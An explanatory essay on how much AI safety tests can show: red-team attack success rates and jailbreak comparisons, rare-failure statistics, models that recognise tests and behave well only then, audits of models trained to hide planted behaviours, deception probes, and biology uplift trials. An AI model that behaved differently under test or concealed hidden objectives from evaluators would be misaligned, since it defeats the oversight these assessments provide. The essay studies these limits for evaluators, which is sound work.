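Skilled red-teamers can get much more evidence from each trial than a benchmark can. Suppose a team's attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If the attack fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe against safe is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.001 from one of 0.0005 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence.

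A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make an attack's failure strong evidence of safety. If the attack also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only two thirds, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did in the first case. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails.

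These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first, the team has to try its attack on a model known to have the weakness. CSET (2025) similarly recommends that red-teamers who test a model's safeguards also test a version without them and compare the two. The second percentage is harder to estimate because doing so requires models known to be acceptable.

The team also has to count whole campaigns rather than individual prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. To run a second independent trial, the team must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

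A failed campaign also provides different evidence from a clean benchmark. It helps testers judge whether a determined attacker can defeat the model's safeguards, but they still need a sample of ordinary prompts to estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful reply by accident.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, which readers then compare across models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. Their two conditions for a meaningful comparison are that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that they measure those quantities accurately.

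The first condition fails when researchers allow different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and a rival method on 31 per cent. But their method had 392 attempts at each request, and the rival had one. They counted a success if the most promising response was harmful. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98 per cent of the time.

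Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating requests can produce harmful responses without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its outputs set high. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88 per cent, and most of the others scored below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

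Some of those 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful either. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. There is nothing wrong with answering it, but doing so raises a model's attack success rate.

Errors by the judge can make equally safe models look different. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 76 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46 per cent. For the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so the reported rate is 60 per cent. Testing more attacks would only make this false difference look more certain. To correct the error, researchers have to check the judge separately on each model's responses.

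### A billion hours of testing

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that meets this requirement has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers could learn from a test without failures. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, her probability that it will run for another t hours is:

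t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, she should give the software an even chance of surviving another thousand. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, she must first watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

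Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the testing nearly twelvefold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Likewise, developers who retrain a model after each successful attack can't assume that the old version's clean results still hold for the new one.

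AI evaluators have a large advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once and finish most trials quickly. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they can establish the same reliability in 16 days. But a popular chatbot receives billions of inputs a day, so the evaluators' speed must be weighed against a very large volume of use. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

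### Extrapolating from near misses

One reply to these results is that counting failures wastes information. A prompt that produced a harmless output once might produce a harmful one in 1 per cent of repeated attempts, but it is counted the same as a prompt that never would. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour.

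They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

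This improves on a clean count, but the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would extend the line a thousand times beyond that range. They also didn't study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

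Other methods make rare outputs more common and then adjust the estimate to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one in which researchers create an unsafe version of a model and sample from that. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The unsafe version has to resemble the original, and the estimate covers only that prompt.

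In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme responses, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, if one prompt in ten passes each of four steps, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long responses.

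Such methods may get below Kaur's boundary, which assumes independent trials with yes-or-no results. But the stepwise search needs milder versions of the behaviour to follow. Very long responses have them, since a long response is a step towards a very long one, but some serious harms may not. Eshra and colleagues also draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

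### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also release a model to a small group first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. CSET suggests controlled releases as a supplement to red-teaming, partly because they show how people use a model. These releases also provide far more trials than most tests. After ten million uses without a harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of harmful outputs.

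The developer has to assume that early users resemble later ones, which is doubtful if the early users are vetted companies and the worry is about criminals. Somebody must also notice the harm before the next stage begins, and the harm must be mild enough to tolerate in the first stage.

Each expansion also goes well beyond the evidence for it. Suppose there have been 10 million clean uses and the next stage will bring 100 million more. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with uses in place of hours, an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance of another clean stage at 10/110, or about 9 per cent. This estimate is pessimistic because their observer is certain that the harm will occur eventually. But good records do end, as when American telephone switches, which had reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, had a large outage in January 1990.

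### Knowing how the system was built

Someone with good reason to think a harm is nearly impossible needs much less testing. Aircraft engineers routinely rely on such reasons, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that strong confidence has to come mostly from prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an observer can expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test only if she more or less believed it before the test.

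A developer's record supports only limited confidence in its next system. If its last ten systems all met the standard and we knew nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is 11/12. Even that figure assumes the new system is like the old ones, but developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

Developers can also combine safeguards. Suppose a model fails to refuse one harmful request in a thousand, and a filter misses one harmful output in a thousand. If these failures are independent, only one harmful request in a million gets through. But they may not be independent, because a disguised request may get past both safeguards. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would write programs that failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs and found that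 they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Another option is to build a system that is easier to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing aircraft computers this way, with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing. A chatbot that answers only a fixed menu of questions is an extreme example.

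## Does behaviour under test show how a system will behave in use?

A chatbot that accepts any question will be used in situations that its testers never tried. To predict how it will behave in use, a developer therefore needs tests with external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting.

External validity can fail because the test differs from use in its tasks, users, tools or duration, or because the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Evaluators can reduce the ordinary differences by making tests more realistic and checking the results against what happens in use. It is harder to deal with a system that recognises tests, because if it behaves well only when tested, its test results look the same as those of a system that always behaves well.

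### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice. One reason is that a test often covers only part of a job. In a study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A test that checked only whether the code worked would have passed it. Agents also lose track of their progress on long tasks, and even a pop-up advertisement can disrupt their work.

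Results also depend on who uses the system. In one study, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. In another, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia.

The most worrying example for safety comes from a study of models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would have missed the change.

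Bengio and colleagues cover research published before December 2025, and newer models have probably overcome some of these weaknesses. In several of the studies, models did worse in use than in tests. That is bad for customers but somewhat reassuring about misuse, since criminals also face long tasks and unexpected obstacles. But tests can also underestimate a model's harm or ability. The study of warm models found more harm than the benchmarks suggested, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from a harness that deleted its reasoning. Without evidence about a particular test, nobody can assume that its errors overstate the danger rather than understate it.

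Evaluators can sometimes correct for a known difference between test and use. Suppose a medical chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1 per cent of conversations with doctors and 5 per cent of conversations with patients. If 80 per cent of test conversations are with doctors, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent. If only 10 per cent of real conversations are with doctors, the rate in use will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 per cent. An evaluator who knows the real mix of users can calculate the second figure from the test data. This works only if the test included both groups and if doctors and patients behave in the test as they do elsewhere. Evaluators also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

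Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that the uncertainty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research non-profit, still considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Even the best available evidence may be weak, so his view is compatible with theirs.

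### When a system can recognise a test

Recent models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

Good behaviour in a test fits both a system that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only under test. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits two incompatible hypotheses. Similarly, a restaurant that is always clean and one that is clean only for announced inspections will get the same inspection report, and ten more announced inspections won't distinguish them.

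Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem about alignment, which here means how far a system keeps to the intended rules or goals in every situation. Let h be the history of an interaction, meaning the inputs and responses so far. A test E can reach only a finite set of histories, H_E. Let θ be a hypothesis about how the system behaves in every possible history. On that hypothesis, the system gives response a with probability π_θ(a | h, z), where z is any information available to the system that is correlated with being tested. The theorem makes three assumptions:

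1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on histories in H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which behaviour depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour on every history in H_E but different behaviour on some histories outside it.

It follows that, for every set of results D that the test could produce:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

To prove this, Santos-Grueiro breaks the probability of a transcript into the probabilities of each input from the evaluator and each response from the system. The evaluator follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption the system responds in the same way. Any transcript is therefore equally probable under both, and no rule for interpreting the results can separate θ from θ′ better than guessing. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the probabilities are the same every time.

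The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and doesn't need the system to recognise anything. A calculator that makes mistakes only with numbers above a billion will pass any test that uses only smaller numbers. A tester can probably catch faults that often affect customers by drawing sums at random from the ones customers enter. But if a system responds to signs of the test itself, it can answer the same question differently in the test and in use, however carefully the evaluator chose the questions.

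### What the theorem leaves open

Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and doesn't make evaluation uninformative. When a system passes a test, the result still rules out every hypothesis on which it would have failed. The theorem also doesn't show that any real system behaves well only under test, or that a system which does so intends to deceive anyone. Its good behaviour may depend on features of the test only because its training didn't prepare it for anything else.

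Most importantly, the theorem doesn't establish how probable θ′ is. Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses, and scientists routinely prefer those that are simpler or fit better with background knowledge. Evaluators can do the same if they have good reason to think that a model's training would not produce a system that behaves well only under test. That reason can't come from the test results alone, since both hypotheses predict them equally well. Mallen, despite his doubts about external validity, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks to further some very long-term goal. His claim is consistent with the theorem, because strong evidence for a claim need not exclude every alternative.

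Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between test and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of response, and I is the amount of information, in nats, that the system's observations contain about whether it is in a test. The formula assumes that test and use are equally likely beforehand. If the observations contain no such information, I is zero and the system must behave the same way in both settings.

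Suppose the only difference between test and use is a clue that would let an ideal observer guess the setting correctly 55 per cent of the time, whichever setting it is. Then I is about 0.005, and the probability of a harmful response can differ between the two settings by at most 10 percentage points. If the observer could guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points. Making tests more realistic therefore helps to limit the effect of a system recognising the test, as well as the effect of ordinary differences between test and use.

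Even a weak clue, though, can make a test a poor guide to rare harms. If the ideal observer guesses correctly 55 per cent of the time, a system that never produced a harmful response in the test could still produce one in up to a tenth of its uses. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the evaluator would need a test so realistic that the observer guessed correctly only 50.05 per cent of the time. The formula gives a worst case, and the actual difference may be far smaller. But an evaluator would find it very hard to show that a test is this realistic. People may fail to tell test transcripts from real ones even when a clue exists, just as a model may fail a task it is capable of doing.

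### How likely would the test be to find a problem?

A regulator can learn something from a clean result without excluding every alternative hypothesis, but she needs to know how likely the assessment was to detect a problem if there were one. Detection is less likely when the tasks are unrealistic or the system recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose that 5 per cent of models like the one under assessment have a certain serious problem, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the problem. An assessment with a 90 per cent detection rate misses 5 of them, so 955 models get a clean result: the 950 without the problem and the 5 that were missed. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a problem from 5 per cent to 5/955, or about 0.5 per cent. An assessment with a 30 per cent detection rate misses 35 of the 50, so a clean result lowers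 the probability only to 35/985, or about 3.6 per cent.

In general, if p is the probability of a problem beforehand and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

After either assessment, a developer would report that the evaluators found no problem, even though the better assessment cut the probability almost tenfold and the worse one cut it by less than a third.

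Repeating a weak assessment helps only if the repeats don't all miss the same problems. Ten independent assessments, each with a 30 per cent detection rate, would all miss a problem 2.8 per cent of the time, so ten clean results would reduce the probability that the model has the problem from 5 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. But if the model recognises every test, all ten may fail for the same reason, and the probability could stay at 3.6 per cent, where it would be after one clean result.

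If the assessment with the 90 per cent detection rate also raises false alarms about a tenth of the sound models, the chance that a flagged model has a real problem is only 32 per cent. Someone then has to investigate further to find out whether it does.

### Measuring the detection rate

Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting problems and seeing how often an assessment finds them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They trained each model not to admit its behaviour when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

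The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. At those detection rates, and still assuming no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 5 per cent suspicion to 3.3 and 2.2 per cent respectively.

The average doesn't show how much the results differed between problems. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that runs longer conversations with a model, it found the deference in 41 attempts but the concern with animals in 37. An evaluator who quotes a detection rate for an assessment therefore has to say which problem the rate applies to.

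These figures show that a serious attempt to find a problem can miss it more often than not. They can't be applied directly to a new commercial model, because a stronger investigator might find more, and problems that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. All 56 models had a planted problem, so the figures also don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that had none.

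The time allowed for an evaluation also affects its reliability. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received only four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Nobody can calculate from the number of days how likely an evaluation is to detect a problem, but there is less reason to trust a finding of no problems when the search was shorter and narrower.

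### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies now require evidence that tests of behaviour can't provide. They accept that such tests can often establish that a model has a capability, or measure its bias on specified inputs, but deny, for the same reason as Santos-Grueiro, that tests can verify the absence of hidden objectives or strategic deception. If two systems behave identically in every test, a natural response is to look inside them.

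Aviation regulators also have to rely on limited evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how a general-purpose AI system might fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet.

Their account of what governments demand is less well supported. California's SB-53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that this requirement makes sense only if developers can show that their models lack properties such as precursors to a loss of control, but they admit that a developer can comply without showing this. They also checked the original text of only four of the 21 laws, policies and other documents in their survey. A government could avoid much of the problem by asking developers to report what they tested and what remains uncertain.

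The remedy they propose is to add evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to the voluntary access that outside evaluators already have. They want developers to provide three kinds of evidence for a safety claim:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from the numbers a model computes while it processes text.
- Activation patching, in which researchers replace some of those numbers with ones from a different input and see how the model's behaviour changes.
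- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the training produced the internal feature in question.

An independent verifier would try to reproduce the results in a secure computing environment, against thresholds set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they do not think the full procedure is feasible yet for the largest models. Their trial would cover only claims that someone can check on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objectives cannot yet be checked this way, although claims of that sort motivated the proposal.

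### What have these methods found?

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the data. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the teams also differed in what data they could see.

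*AuditBench* offers a cleaner comparison because the same agent investigated the same models with different tools. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. One of the tools reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

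The most successful tool used no internal evidence. It had a second model write many varied pieces of text for the model under investigation to continue. Seth and Sankarapu count *AuditBench* among the results that favour interpretability, but it only partly supports their view. It did not test their combination of three methods, which might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes used the tool too little or failed to draw the right conclusion.

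Some results for probes look much stronger. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that detected 95 per cent of them would catch 95 and wrongly flag 999 honest ones.

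A more basic difficulty is finding examples on which to check such a detector. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack these examples. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test whether a detector recognises it, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

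Labelling behaviour as deceptive is hard because the same behaviour can have different explanations. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A language model that says something false may likewise be following a learned pattern, or playing a dishonest character because researchers asked it to. Sometimes a prompt also seems to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie might be better described as honest.

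Researchers can test some of these explanations, for example by changing what the other party in a conversation appears to believe and seeing whether the model adjusts what it says. But to interpret the result they need an account of what it means for a language model to believe or intend something, and Smith and colleagues think that in the worst case there may be no definite answer for current models. They also point out that a detector that asks the model follow-up questions needs reliable examples just as much as one based on interpretability.

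Smith and colleagues still think that a detector with any signal could reduce risk. Suppose a probe catches half of the problems that an assessment with a 30 per cent detection rate misses. Together they would miss 35 per cent of problems, and a clean result from both would lower a 5 per cent suspicion to about 1.8 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the assessment alone. But justifying the 1.8 per cent figure requires knowing that the probe catches half of what the assessment misses, and there are not yet enough trustworthy examples of strategic deception to measure this.

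## Can tests establish a risk, and whether it is acceptable?

Even if evaluators could predict a model's response to every request, the risk would depend on people and defences outside the model. A model that gives perfect instructions for growing a virus adds little risk if nobody who would misuse them can get into a laboratory, while a mediocre model may add a lot if it lets thousands of fraudsters write convincing letters in languages they don't speak.

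To get from a capability to a risk, evaluators need a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could use a system to cause which harm, and by what steps. The threat model lists factors that a capability score leaves out, and someone then has to measure or estimate each one.

### Putting numbers on a threat model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a way to do this for cyberattacks. It uses four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm that a successful attack does. In the simplest case, the expected harm in a year is their product:

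H = N × f × p × d

Suppose 200 groups (N) each launch 5 attacks a year (f), 2 per cent of the attacks succeed (p), and each success does $1 million of damage (d). The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to $30 million. If the model also makes attacks so easy that another 200 groups take them up, it rises to $60 million. The new groups account for $30 million of that $40 million increase, but tests of the model don't measure how many groups will take up attacks.

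An attack's chance of success depends on several steps, and a model may help with some more than others. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 90, 80 and 5 per cent, so that 3.6 per cent of attacks succeed. A model that makes the first step certain raises the overall success rate only to 4 per cent, while one that raises the last step's rate to 50 per cent raises the overall rate to 36 per cent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends breaking threats into steps partly to find such bottlenecks, so that evaluators know which skills are worth testing.

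Researchers can measure some of these values. Benchmarks and simulated attacks provide evidence about individual steps. Threat intelligence and past cases show how often people attacked, and with what results, before they had much help from AI. But a benchmark score doesn't translate directly into a real-world success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* reports that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack on its own.

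Experts therefore have to estimate the link. For the cyber models, nine cybersecurity specialists gave ranges for how far AI at a given level would change each factor. Language models provided more estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same procedure for AI risks in general.

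*Mapping AI Benchmark Data* defends relying on experts by pointing out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses their estimates for the risks of power plants. The comparison of methods is fair, but nuclear engineers have decades of operating records to correct their estimates, and nobody has such records for attacks that use this year's models. The estimates still help people see which assumption they disagree about and which one would change the answer most.

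### A trial with novices in a laboratory

With biological weapons, developers have worried a good deal about how much a model raises a novice's chance of success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the best direct attempt so far to measure this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with hardly any laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

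The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. Participants received no protocol, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

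The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on this outcome, nor on any single task when they counted everyone who had enrolled.

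Someone looking only at benchmarks would probably have expected more, since leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The participants' records suggest some reasons for the gap. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

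### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

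If AI doubled the odds, a trial like this would find no significant difference 64 per cent of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would do so at least 95 per cent of the time. The lack of significance on its own therefore favours "no difference" over "doubled odds" by a ratio of only about three to two. The confidence interval for the main outcome is also wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting novices' success to a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

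There were also some signs of benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. This matters for risk because people who get further in eight weeks might finish the work if they had twenty.

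The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a tenfold uplift very unlikely for people like these using models like these. The most alarming readings of the benchmarks would suggest an uplift closer to tenfold.

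### What did the trial measure?

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, proposes asking two questions about any AI safety evaluation, namely what it actually measured and what claims that measurement supports. She learned to ask them about laboratory papers. If treated cells contain less of a protein, for instance, the treatment may have reduced production or made the cells break the protein down faster, and measuring the amount can't distinguish the two. Likewise, she argues, a model's success at spotting errors planted in a published protocol doesn't show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

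Batalis stresses that a result can be narrow without being flawed. Her questions also help in choosing between kinds of study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices to answer written questions, write code and do other work on a computer. Such a study can measure whether AI helps people find the right answer, but not whether they can then keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues measured the latter, at much greater expense.

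Even so, their trial covers only part of a threat model. It measured how often paid volunteers met set criteria in a well-stocked laboratory. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment without attracting attention, and join the steps into one project. But the participants worked alone, couldn't study between sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks, while an attacker could take a year and get help from a friend. It isn't obvious whether the trial was easier or harder than an attack overall.

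The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. The participants got GPT-5 only partway through, and Hong and colleagues published their findings about six months after the last session. A newer model that gets the DNA sequences right could remove the obstacle that held back many participants. The researchers warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Somebody could repeat the trial with newer models, but a study this long will often describe models that developers have already replaced.

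The result also can't be extended to experts, because the trial excluded anyone with more than about two weeks of relevant laboratory work. A trained virologist might get much more out of the same model, since she can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, or she might gain less, since she already knows most of what it could tell her. The trial provides no evidence to favour either possibility.

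### How much evidence is enough?

A regulator who has this trial's results might still have to decide whether to treat mid-2025 models as safe for novices to use. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence alone cannot settle such a decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure before we accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but a factory can accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence.

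The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It challenges the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and what society does with the answers, but not the scientific reasoning in between.

Rudner's best example is the choice of significance level. If AI made no difference to cell culture, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least as large as the one in Hong's trial about 6 per cent of the time. That lead isn't significant by the usual 5 per cent standard, but it would be by a 10 per cent standard. A laxer standard catches more real effects but raises more false alarms, and we can't learn from the biology whether a missed effect or a false alarm is worse. A biosecurity official might well prefer the laxer standard, while a court deciding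 whether to fine a developer might want a stricter one.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists make such choices throughout their research, not just when they draw conclusions. Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists used new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless would miss some cancers and lead to weak regulation, while calling every one malignant would make dioxins look more dangerous than they are and cost industry money.

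The size of a study has similar consequences. There were 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of rats, there would be half an extra case on average, which the study could not have detected. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to read the result as proof that the dose was safe.

Hong and colleagues had to decide how to treat the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. They reported the results both ways, and the lead in cell culture was significant when they left these people out but not when they counted them as failures. AI evaluators make the same kinds of choice when they score borderline answers or runs in which a model cheated.

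On Douglas's account, values help only to settle how much doubt to tolerate and which way to lean when the evidence is unclear. They shouldn't decide what is true, since wanting dioxins to be harmless is no evidence that they are. Leaning towards caution also has drawbacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

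### One test result, two decisions

A simple calculation shows how the costs of error enter. Suppose that after all its tests, a developer and its regulator agree that there is a 2 per cent probability that a new model is dangerous, in the sense that it would cause some specified serious harm. They can release it now or delay it for three months to add safeguards. Let q be the probability of danger, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from delaying a safe one. If they want the lowest expected loss, they should release the model when:

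q × L < (1 − q) × D

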